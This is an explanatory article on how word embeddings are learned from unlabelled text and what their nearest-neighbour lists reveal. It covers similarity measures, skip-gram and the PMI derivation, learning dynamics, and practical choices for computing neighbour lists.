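# Word Embeddings Learned from Unlabelled Text and What Their Nearest Neighbours Show

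## Word vectors and their nearest neighbours

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a language-processing system. Language models, which predict the next word of a text from the words before it, compute with these vectors rather than with spellings. A model learns the vectors from large quantities of ordinary text, and words with related meanings tend to end up with similar vectors. A common way to find out what the vectors encode is to pick a word and list its nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are closest to its own. Anyone with a copy of the vectors can do this on a laptop without running the model.

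### From text to a table of vectors

A model's corpus is the text it learns from, and its vocabulary is the fixed set of distinct words for which it keeps a vector. The vocabulary is far smaller than the corpus because most words in a text are repeats. A corpus of Shakespeare has about 884,000 words but only about 31,000 distinct ones (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A Google collection of a trillion words has 13 million distinct ones, even excluding those that appear fewer than 40 times. Builders of simple word vectors often keep only the 10,000 to 50,000 most frequent words, and Jurafsky and Martin consider the rarer ones generally not worth having.

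Any such cut-off leaves words out, and collecting more text does not solve the problem, since new names and technical terms keep turning up. The number of distinct words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length. Current language models avoid this problem by working with tokens, the units of text they take as input. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while other words are split into pieces that the model can recombine. In the 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three in "Energieinhalt" (energy content). Older writing on language also uses "token" for a single occurrence of a word in running text.

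Unlabelled text has no annotations marking, for example, "France" as a country or "frog" as an animal. A model can still learn from it by predicting a word from its surroundings. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually appears in the text, then adjusts the vectors to improve the next prediction. The neighbours are interesting because if the vectors for countries end up close together, the model has grouped them without being given a list of countries.

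The learned vectors are stored in a table, the embedding matrix, with one row for each word or token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ entries and each vector has $d$ numbers, the table has $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the four tokens of "thanks for all the" are numbered 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 in the vocabulary, so the model looks up those four rows. From then on it uses only the rows, not the letters. At the start of training, the rows for "cat" and "cats" are therefore as unrelated as those for "cat" and "theorem", and any similarity between them has to come from the text. In a modern model the table is large. *The Embedding Layer*, a teaching page, gives its size for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, as 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each, which comes to about 525 million numbers and a gigabyte of storage.

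Each row of the table is a static vector, meaning that it is the same wherever the word occurs. "Mouse" has one row for both the rodent and the computer device. This is too crude for understanding a sentence, so language models use the row only as a starting point. When "bank" comes at the end of a sentence about walking beside a pond, the model combines its row with information from the earlier words, layer after layer. The resulting vector differs from the one the model would compute for "bank" in a sentence about a loan. Vectors computed afresh for each occurrence in this way are called contextual. One can look up a single set of neighbours for the static vector of "bank", whereas each of its contextual vectors has its own neighbours.

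### The distributional hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a system to learn about word meanings from text alone is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth arrived at it in the 1950s. They noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur near the same words, such as "eye" and "examined". Harris described the difference in meaning between two words as "corresponding roughly to the amount of difference in their environments" (quoted by Jurafsky and Martin). Firth's version, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", is the one most papers on the subject repeat.

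An unfamiliar word can illustrate the hypothesis. Suppose someone who has never heard of ongchoi reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice and that its leaves go with salty sauces. They have already come across spinach sautéed with garlic over rice, chard stems and leaves, and salty collard greens. They can infer, without a definition or a look at the plant, that ongchoi is some sort of leafy green, because it appears in contexts similar to those of words they already know. The inference is correct, though botanically ongchoi is related to morning glory. A program that records the contexts of words can find the same similarity.

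Harris and Firth, usually cited together as founders of this idea, held different theories. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette read both closely and find that their accounts of meaning diverge in many ways. Harris's is confined to the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth's is open to a broader context around the words. Sahlgren explains that Harris proposed a method for linguistics that sorts the elements of a language into classes whose members have similar distributions, and that he thought such a description could be complete without appeal to meaning. Word vectors learned from text alone are closer to Harris's programme than to Firth's, since the only context available to the model is other words.

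The hypothesis is also a claim about tendencies, so it allows for words that have similar contexts but different meanings, and for aspects of a word that context does not settle. Jurafsky and Martin claim only that a learner can pick up *some* aspects of meaning from text alone. Which aspects is an empirical question, and looking at neighbour lists is one of the easier ways to investigate it.

### Measuring how close two vectors are

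Finding neighbours requires a measure of how close two vectors are. Four definitions cover nearly all practical uses. Let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$ and $b = (b_1, \dots, b_d)$ be two vectors.

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_db_d$$

It is high when the two vectors have large values in the same places. The length of a vector is its distance from the origin, by Pythagoras's theorem:

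$$|a| = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_d^2}$$

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, which is the length of their difference, $|a - b|$. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The division removes the effect of length, so cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unlike a distance, cosine similarity is higher for closer vectors.

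Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours for the same word. Suppose the query word, the word whose neighbours one wants, is at (1, 1), and two candidates are at (3, 3) and (1, 0.2). The nearest candidate is (3, 3) by cosine similarity but (1, 0.2) by Euclidean distance.

| Candidate | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Distance after scaling all vectors to length 1 |
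|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The point (3, 3) lies in the same direction as the query but three times as far from the origin, so it is the nearest neighbour by cosine, with a value of 1. The point (1, 0.2) lies in a somewhat different direction but is closer to the query, so it is the nearest neighbour by distance.

Cosine and Euclidean distance can also give different nearest neighbours for real word counts. The simplest word vectors count how often other words appear nearby, and Jurafsky and Martin give such counts from Wikipedia for three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer". The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, while the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018, as their meanings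 would suggest. By Euclidean distance, however, the nearest neighbour of "digital" is "cherry", at about 2,404, rather than "information", at about 2,833. This happens because "information" occurs so often near "data" and "computer" that its vector is more than twice as long as that of "digital", although the two point in almost the same direction.

In count vectors, length largely reflects frequency, because a common word occurs with more words and occurs with each of them more often. The raw dot product grows with length, so it ranks frequent words too high, which is the opposite of the fault with distance. Cosine similarity corrects both faults by dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths, which is why it has become by far the most common measure.

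The disagreement between cosine and distance disappears if one first divides every vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1. Expanding the squared distance between two vectors gives

$$|a - b|^2 = |a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b$$

With both lengths equal to 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, which leaves

$$|a - b|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$$

After scaling, the distance falls as the cosine rises, so both measures rank the words in the same order. In the last column of the table, which uses scaled vectors, (3, 3) is at distance 0 from the query and (1, 0.2) is at distance 0.58, the square root of 2 − 2 × 0.832. A report that gives neighbours "by Euclidean distance" may therefore give the same list as one that uses cosine, or a very different one, depending on whether its writers scaled the vectors first.

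### Neighbour lists and why people read them

A neighbour list is the $k$ words whose vectors are closest to the query word's vector, usually with $k = 10$. To make one by cosine similarity, a program computes the cosine between the query word's vector and that of each of the other $|V| - 1$ words in the vocabulary, then keeps the $k$ words with the highest values. It leaves out the query word because its cosine with itself is always 1.

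People look at a word's nearest neighbours because the learned vector itself is close to unreadable. Earlier vectors were easier to read. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues, whose work in the 1950s introduced the idea of a word's meaning as a point in space, gave each word three scores, for how pleasant it is, how intense an emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. "Heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6, and a reader can see from the first score that it is unpleasant. Count vectors are also readable, though long. The 442 in the vector for "cherry" is the number of times "pie" appeared near it. Learned vectors typically have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, or several thousand in large language models, and there is no key to what each coordinate means. Jurafsky and Martin print a 50-number vector in full. It begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095, and nothing in it would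 let a reader guess which word it stands for.

Rotating the whole space about the origin changes the vectors' coordinates but preserves every length, angle and distance. In the two-dimensional example, a clockwise rotation of 45 degrees moves the query from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) and the candidate from (1, 0.2) to (0.85, −0.57), but they are still 0.80 apart with a cosine of 0.83. If a training method depends on the vectors only through their dot products, every orientation fits equally well, so the axes need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Some researchers have tried to show that particular coordinates carry particular meanings, and a few coordinates may. A neighbour list depends only on the distances or angles between vectors, so rotation does not change it.

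For one set of vectors made with GloVe, a 2014 method that learns from the co-occurrence counts of a whole corpus, Jurafsky and Martin list the seven words closest to "frog": "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Most readers will know three of these. The other four are scientific names for groups of frogs, and someone who had never seen them could make a fair guess at their meaning from the other words in the list, much as with ongchoi. Their presence also suggests that the corpus must have included a good deal of writing about zoology. Similarly, a much-reprinted list for "France" consists of other countries. A reader could not learn this much from any single coordinate of either vector.

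## How training on unlabelled text produces the vectors

When a model learns by predicting words from their surroundings, the correct answers are already in the text, so a billion words contain about a billion training problems. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The main methods differ in what the model predicts and how they score the prediction. All of them start from a table of random numbers and change it slightly after each problem.

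### Predicting the next word

Before neural networks, most language models were tables of counts. A trigram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often it followed the previous two words in the corpus. Longer contexts are impractical because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a complete table for sequences of ten words would need about $10^{50}$ entries. Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so adding "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to the corpus does not make "A dog was running in a room" more likely.

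Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, addressed both problems with a neural network that learns a vector for each word. To predict a word, the network looks up the rows of the preceding two to five words in one embedding matrix and joins them end to end into a long vector $x$. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$y = b + Wx + U\tanh(q + Hx)$$

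Here $b$, $q$, $W$, $U$ and $H$ hold numbers that the network learns along with the embedding matrix, and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Training raises the logarithm of the probability of the word that came next. The derivative of that logarithm is $1 - p$ with respect to the correct word's score and $-p$ with respect to each other word's score, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that word. If the network gave the correct word a probability of 0.02 and some wrong word 0.30, the derivatives are 0.98 and −0.30, so the update raises the correct word's score and lowers the wrong word's score. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to convert these derivatives into a correction to $x$. Each preceding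 word's row receives the part of the correction that belongs to its own section of $x$. The rows of words outside the window do not change.

The rows for "cat" and "dog" become similar even though the procedure never compares the two words directly. The network is a smooth function of its input, so similar rows produce similar predictions. Since much the same words follow "cat" and "dog", the network can predict well after both with the same weights if their rows are close together. Training on a sentence about a cat then also improves predictions for sentences about dogs.

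The network predicted better than the counting models of its time. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model gave a perplexity of 252 on unseen text, against 312 for the best counting model. On Associated Press news, with 14 million words of training text, the figures were 109 and 117. Training the news model took three weeks on 40 processors for five passes through the text. Bengio and colleagues calculated that 99.7% of the arithmetic went into the output scores, because every prediction required a score for each of 17,964 words. They had also tried fixing the word vectors in advance from raw co-occurrence counts, without success.

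### A ranking loss on corrupted windows

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, removed the expensive step by giving up probabilities. They wanted good word vectors rather than a model of the next word, and for that purpose it was enough to train a network to score how plausible a stretch of text is. They took windows of 11 words from Wikipedia and made corrupted copies by replacing the middle word with a random one. Write $f(s)$ for the network's score for a real window $s$, and $f(s^w)$ for its score when the word $w$ has taken the middle place. The loss for the pair is

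$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - f(s) + f(s^{w})\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when the real window scores at least 1 higher than the corrupted one. Below that margin, the loss grows as the difference shrinks or turns negative.

For example, suppose the real window is "wine from france and italy" and the program replaces "france" with a randomly drawn word, "scratched", to make the corrupted window "wine from scratched and italy". Suppose the network, still poorly trained, gives the real window a score $f(s)$ of 0.3 and the corrupted one a score $f(s^w)$ of 0.1. The loss is 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. Because the loss is above zero, the update adjusts the row for "france" to raise $f(s)$ and the row for "scratched" to lower $f(s^w)$. "Wine", "from", "and" and "italy" occur in both windows, so their rows receive both corrections. The network's other weights change too. Once the real window scores at least 1 higher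 than the corrupted one, the loss is zero and this pair no longer changes the weights.

Sometimes the random word fits. If the program draws "spain", the corrupted window is still good English, but the update lowers its score. However, "spain" is also the real middle word of many similar windows, and there the updates raise its score. Over the whole corpus, a word's score in a given slot comes to depend roughly on how often the word occurs there. The words "france" and "spain" fit many of the same slots, so they need similar scores there, and the network produces similar scores when their rows are similar.

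Each update needs two scores, whereas softmax would need one for each of the 30,000 words in Collobert and Weston's vocabulary. Training on 631 million words took about a week on one computer. The network uses the words on both sides of the gap. Collobert and Weston suggested that earlier language models might not have produced good word vectors because they used only the preceding words.

They also trained a similar network on labelled data, using pairs of related words from WordNet, a hand-built database of about 150,000 words and the relations between them. The resulting vectors were also good but covered fewer words. For example, WordNet doesn't include "Dreamcast", the name of a games console, but the network trained on Wikipedia learned a vector for it. Collobert, Weston and colleagues later extended the unlabelled training to about 852 million words in *Natural Language Processing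 (almost) from Scratch* (2011). The often reprinted neighbours of "France" come from this family of models.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) simplified the network until it could learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The paper proposed two designs, one that predicts a word from the words around it and another, skip-gram, that predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* added negative sampling, which replaces the softmax with a few yes-or-no decisions. The word2vec software made skip-gram with negative sampling popular.

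Skip-gram keeps two tables. One holds a word vector for each word, and the other holds a context vector for each word, for the times when it appears as somebody else's neighbour in the text. The training data are pairs of a word $w$ and a context word $c$ that occurs within a few places of it. For each real pair, the program draws $k$ random context words $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the negative samples. Using the same letters for the vectors, the loss is

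$$L = -\log \sigma(w \cdot c) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-w \cdot c_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a dot product into a probability that the pair is real. Training raises this probability for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. Without these negative samples, the model could lower the loss by giving all words long vectors that point the same way.

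Differentiating the loss gives the update to the word vector, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\Bigl[\bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot c)\bigr)\,c \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(w \cdot c_i)\,c_i\Bigr]$$

The word vector moves towards the context vector of the real pair and away from those of the negative samples. It moves further when the model's probability was further off. The real pair's context vector also moves towards the word vector, while those of the negative samples move away from it. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the equations for these updates in detail. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) finds that each update to a word vector is also a number times a context vector in a wider class of methods.

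This form of update explains why words that share contexts move together. Suppose that, early in training, "france" has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and "spain" has (−0.1, 0.2), so their cosine is 0. Each then occurs near "border", whose context vector is (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, this example omits the negative samples, holds the vector for "border" fixed and uses a step size of 1. The dot products are 0.20 and 0.10, so the factors $1 - \sigma$ are 0.450 and 0.475. The updates move "france" to (0.470, 0.460) and "spain" to (0.185, 0.580). Their cosine is now 0.88, although neither word's update used the other's vector.

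The same holds for the average update over the whole corpus. Let $P(c \mid w)$ be the share of $w$'s pairs in which the context word is $c$, and $P(c)$ the share of $c$ among all pairs. Per occurrence of $w$, the average push on its vector is

$$\sum_c \bigl[\,P(c \mid w)\,\sigma(-w \cdot c) - k\,P(c)\,\sigma(w \cdot c)\,\bigr]\,c$$

Only the vector's current position and $P(c \mid w)$, the word's distribution over contexts, differ here from word to word. If two equally frequent words had exactly the same distribution, their vectors would climb the same surface. That surface has no separate peaks, because the logarithm of $\sigma$ is concave, so with small enough steps the two vectors would never move further apart. Real words never share their contexts exactly. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg agreed that words in similar contexts should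 end up with similar vectors, but added that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram maximises the dot product of similar words.

Two words become neighbours in this table by occurring near the same words, rather than near each other. When "paris" occurs near "france", the update brings the word vector of "france" closer to the *context* vector of "paris", which belongs to the other table. People usually discard the context vectors after training and look for neighbours among the word vectors. The word vectors of "france" and "spain" are close because each word occurs near words like "border" and "minister", even if the two seldom occur together. The words "france" and "paris" can also be neighbours, to the extent that they share contexts.

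GloVe and fastText are two other common methods. GloVe fits its vectors to the co-occurrence counts so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the number of times they occur together. fastText trains much as skip-gram does, but it learns vectors for short strings of letters and represents a word as the sum of the vectors for its pieces. "Cat" and "cats" therefore share some of these vectors from the start, and a word that never appeared in the corpus can still get a vector.

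### What the dot products approximate

Skip-gram learns from one pair at a time, but Levy and Goldberg worked out what the dot products would be if training reached its optimum. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the number of pairs that contain each word, and $|D|$ the total number of pairs. Write $x$ for the dot product $w \cdot c$. Collecting everything in the objective that depends on this pair gives

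$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The first term comes from the real occurrences of the pair. The second comes from the negative samples, which produce the pair by chance at a rate that depends only on how common the two words are. At the optimum the derivative is zero:

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, taking logarithms gives

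$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Linguists used it to measure association between words long before word2vec.

Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 word–context pairs, in which "france" occurs 1,000 times as the word and "paris" 500 times as the context. By chance, the two would occur together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times. If they occur together 50 times, that is 100 times as often as expected by chance, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.61. With five negative samples per real pair, the target for the dot product is 4.61 − ln 5 = 4.61 − 1.61 = 3.00.

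| Joint occurrences | Ratio to chance | PMI | Target with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The forces balance when the dot product is 3.00. The 50 real occurrences push it up with a total force of 50 × 0.048, or 2.4, and the expected 2.5 negative samples push it down with a total force of 2.5 × 0.952, also about 2.4.

The table also shows that PMI handles rare pairs poorly. A single joint occurrence, which could easily be an accident, is twice the number expected by chance and gives a PMI of 0.69. Without that occurrence, the PMI would be minus infinity. Most pairs of words in a large vocabulary never occur together in a given corpus, so most PMI values are minus infinity.

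The result is exact only if the vectors have enough coordinates for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the others. In practice they have a few hundred, for a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of words, so the dot products can't all take their ideal values. Frequent pairs contribute more to the loss, so training fits them more closely and leaves larger errors on rare ones. Using 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and $k = 5$, Levy and Goldberg found that the objective was 39% away from its optimal value with 100 coordinates, 36% with 500 and 7% with 1,000.

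Levy and Goldberg also obtained useful word vectors without training a network. They computed PMI − log $k$ from the counts, set negative values to zero and used each word's row of the resulting table as its vector. These vectors beat word2vec's on two tests of word similarity. Setting negative values to zero has some intuitive appeal, because people readily connect "Canada" with "snow" but would not think to record that "Canada" seldom occurs with "desert". Bengio and colleagues had failed with vectors made from co-occurrence data eleven years earlier, but they had used raw frequencies, which common words dominate.

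### The order in which training picks up structure

The PMI result describes where training would end if it had enough coordinates and time. It does not determine which approximation a model settles on when it has too few, or what it learns first. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer both questions for a close approximation to word2vec. They replace the loss with a simpler polynomial that agrees with it when the vectors are small, and use one table for both words and contexts. With suitable weights on the pairs, the dot products then approximate a different matrix:

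$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair and $P_iP_j$ is the probability expected by chance. $M$ is close to PMI for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, but it stays between −2 and 2. In the example, $M$ is 1.96 if "france" and "paris" occur together 50 times, 0.67 if they do so once and −2 if they never do.

The absence of infinities matters because an ordinary least-squares fit to the PMI values uses most of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together, whose values are extreme. Karkada and colleagues compared the options on a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for relatedness. Vectors fitted to $M$ scored 0.755, about the same as word2vec's 0.744, while vectors fitted to PMI scored 0.448. Setting negative PMI values to zero raised that score to 0.740.

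What a model learns first depends on the main components of $M$. A component gives every word a score, positive or negative, and has a strength $\lambda$. Multiplying the scores of two words, weighting by the strength and adding up over all components gives back the entry of $M$ for that pair. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the vectors start out very small and suitably aligned, each component grows independently of the others along an S-shaped curve. The $k$-th component reaches about half its final strength at time

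$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}$$

where $s_k^2$ is its strength at the start. If two components both start at 0.001 and their final strengths are 10 and 1, the times are 0.92 and 6.9. The strong one is nearly complete before the weak one is noticeable. A random start gives the same behaviour in the limit of very small vectors, though for that case the argument is a derivation that they believe could be made rigorous rather than a full proof.

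In training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest components were broad topics. The words closest to the first were personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", which are typical of biographies. The words closest to the second were "government", "council" and "national", and those closest to the third were "adjacent", "located" and "built", from descriptions of places. Around the eleventh was a military component with "combat", "enemy" and "artillery". By the hundredth, the closest words no longer had anything obvious in common. The number of coordinates in the vectors limits how many components they can hold, so a model with few coordinates resembles a larger one that stopped training early, with the broad topics but not the finer distinctions. The components of real word2vec mix slightly as they grow but otherwise follow the theory closely. Karkada and colleagues did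 not test GloVe, or models that keep separate word and context tables, as word2vec usually does.

An earlier paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), found the same order in networks that learn which properties belong to which items. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of such data than the one between birds and fish, and the networks learn it sooner.

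Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why text should produce this order too. They start from the observation, which they checked on a corpus, that words closer together in WordNet's tree of categories tend to occur together more often. For the four words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", let the entry of $M$ be $a$ for a word with itself, $b$ for two different animals or two different plants, and $c$ for an animal with a plant. The component that separates animals from plants has strength $a + b - 2c$, and the one that separates "bird" from "fish" has strength $a - b$. The difference is $2(b - c)$, so the broad distinction is stronger whenever words on the same branch occur together more than words on different branches. With the values that Nava and Wyart fitted to a taxonomy of organisms, the strengths are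 2.11 and 1.80.

They prove a general version for regular trees, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree. Real counts scatter widely around the average for each distance, but the predicted splits still appeared in vectors they computed from a corpus by decomposing $M$, and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. They excluded candidate words with more than one meaning, which makes the test cleaner but also easier than one with an arbitrary vocabulary.

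### From word pairs to next-token prediction

Current language models, like the model of Bengio and colleagues, are trained to predict the next token with a softmax over the vocabulary, but they use all the preceding text to do so. This makes the matrix behind the vectors harder to describe, because each column represents a whole context instead of a single word, and nearly all of these contexts occur only once.

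In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each distinct context. Each entry starts as 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if it does not, and the column's average is then subtracted. Unlike PMI, the entries do not depend on how often the word follows the context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training leads the word and context vectors to approximate the components of this matrix, and that stronger components develop first. On artificial sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the first component separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals.

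Their assumptions are strong, however. They treat each context's vector as free to take any value, unconstrained by the network between input and output, and they derive the order of learning for a squared loss rather than the logarithmic loss that language models use. The result on the final vectors also assumes at least as many coordinates as words in the vocabulary, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 times as many tokens in its vocabulary as coordinates. The theory is therefore better as evidence that next-token prediction *can* produce categories from co-occurrence alone than as a description of what happens in a particular large model.

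In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) sort a token's statistics by how much context they involve. The simplest is the distribution of answers across all sequences that contain the token. The next also takes one other token into account, the one after that takes two, and so on. When training starts from very small random numbers, the rows of the embedding matrix reflect the simplest statistic first and the others later. In a model learning to add, the vectors for numbers first formed a line ordered by size, and odd and even numbers separated later.

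The gradient explains this too. A term that involves more context tokens is a product of more embedding values. If these values are all around 0.01, each additional factor makes the term roughly a hundred times smaller, so at first it hardly changes the row. As the values grow during training, this suppression disappears. Yao and colleagues derive this for simple feed-forward networks and for attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions, and they extend the analysis to a real language-model training run. Larger random starting values weaken the early suppression, so how clearly the stages appear depends on the starting size the developer chooses.

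### What a transformer adds

Skip-gram directly takes the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, so one can write down the value that the product should take. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, a token's row in the embedding matrix passes through dozens of layers of attention and other operations before it affects a prediction. Corrections to the row pass back through the same layers, which are also changing during training, so no formula as simple as PMI − log $k$ describes the resulting vectors.

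The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of $h$, the last layer's contextual vector, with that token's row in the unembedding matrix at the network's output. The gradient is the same as in the 2003 model. If $p$ is the probability the model gives a token, each prediction moves the correct token's row towards $h$ in proportion to $1 - p$, and every other token's row away from $h$ in proportion to its $p$. Tokens that could follow the same contexts therefore get similar updates, much as words did in skip-gram.

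In a model with separate embedding (input) and unembedding (output) matrices, training corrects the rows of the two at very different rates. Every prediction changes every row of the unembedding matrix a little. A row of the embedding matrix changes only when its token appears in the input, which may be seldom for a rare token. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) reports results consistent with this in two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The arrangement of their vectors quickly came to match a range of measures of meaning and grammar. Frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" settled first, while rarer words still showed traces of their random starting values at the end of training.

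*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dated the change more precisely for the unembedding matrix. In Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and during that period it became possible to recover WordNet categories such as animals from its rows with a simple classifier. The layers sometimes learned a distinction before the matrix did. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues scored the same contextual vector with the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The vector already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early matrix could not yet turn it into the right prediction.

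To test whether the unembedding matrix's learning speed caused the gap, the researchers trained small models that differed only in the step size used for that matrix. Larger steps organised the matrix earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss, though they trained each model only once. Neighbours in the unembedding matrix of a partly trained model can therefore look less orderly than what its layers already compute.

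## Choosing a measure of closeness and computing the list

Making a neighbour list takes six steps:

1. Choose the matrix whose rows to compare.
2. Filter the vocabulary.
3. Centre and normalise the vectors if they need it.
4. Compute the similarity between the query word and every other word.
5. Exclude the query word.
6. Keep the $k$ most similar words.

If every row of the embedding matrix has length 1, multiplying the matrix by the query word's vector gives all the cosines at once. A laptop can do this in under a second, even for Llama 3.1 8B. Choices such as the measure of closeness matter more than the arithmetic, and bad ones often leave recognisable signs in the list.

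### The matrix and the vocabulary

With skip-gram, the program should compare the query's word vector with other word vectors. Comparing it with context vectors instead finds words that occur near the query in the text. If the list for "france" contains "eiffel" and "riviera" rather than other countries, the program may have made this mistake.

In a language model, the choice is between the embedding and unembedding matrices. Some models use a single matrix for both, which developers call weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares the lengths of the rows in OLMo-1B, a small open model, after 20 billion tokens of training. The rows of a separate embedding matrix had barely moved from their starting values. A separate unembedding matrix had changed much more, and the tied matrix closely resembled it. Neighbours in a tied matrix therefore mostly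 reflect which tokens the model predicts in similar contexts. In a separate embedding matrix from early in training, many neighbour lists would still be close to random.

Most entries in a large vocabulary are rare. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues sampled entries at random for *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) and drew words like "rubato", "krimuk" and "ycko". *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the embedding of a token that occurs once in the training text receives at most a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal of one that occurs about a million times. The rarer token's neighbours are therefore close to random, and usually include misspellings, word fragments and bits of computer code unrelated to the query.

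A frequency cut-off removes most of these, but it also removes good rare neighbours, such as "leptodactylidae" for "frog". It is best to fix the cut-off before looking at any lists, since otherwise one can adjust it until the lists look convincing. Developers often do not publish token frequencies, but a token's number in the vocabulary can be a rough substitute. In GPT-2, an older open language model from OpenAI, rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between number and frequency in a corpus of nine billion tokens.

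### Cosine, dot product or Euclidean distance

For vectors of length 1, all three measures rank the words in the same order. For unscaled vectors, the choice depends on whether length is informative about meaning. In learned vectors, length depends on frequency, and the relation differs between models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. But in OLMo-1B's unembedding matrix, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls.

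As with count vectors, the dot product tends to favour words with long vectors, and Euclidean distance tends to favour words with short ones. In GPT-2's unembedding matrix, many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" that hardly appeared in the training data, so the dot product can favour rare tokens instead of common words.

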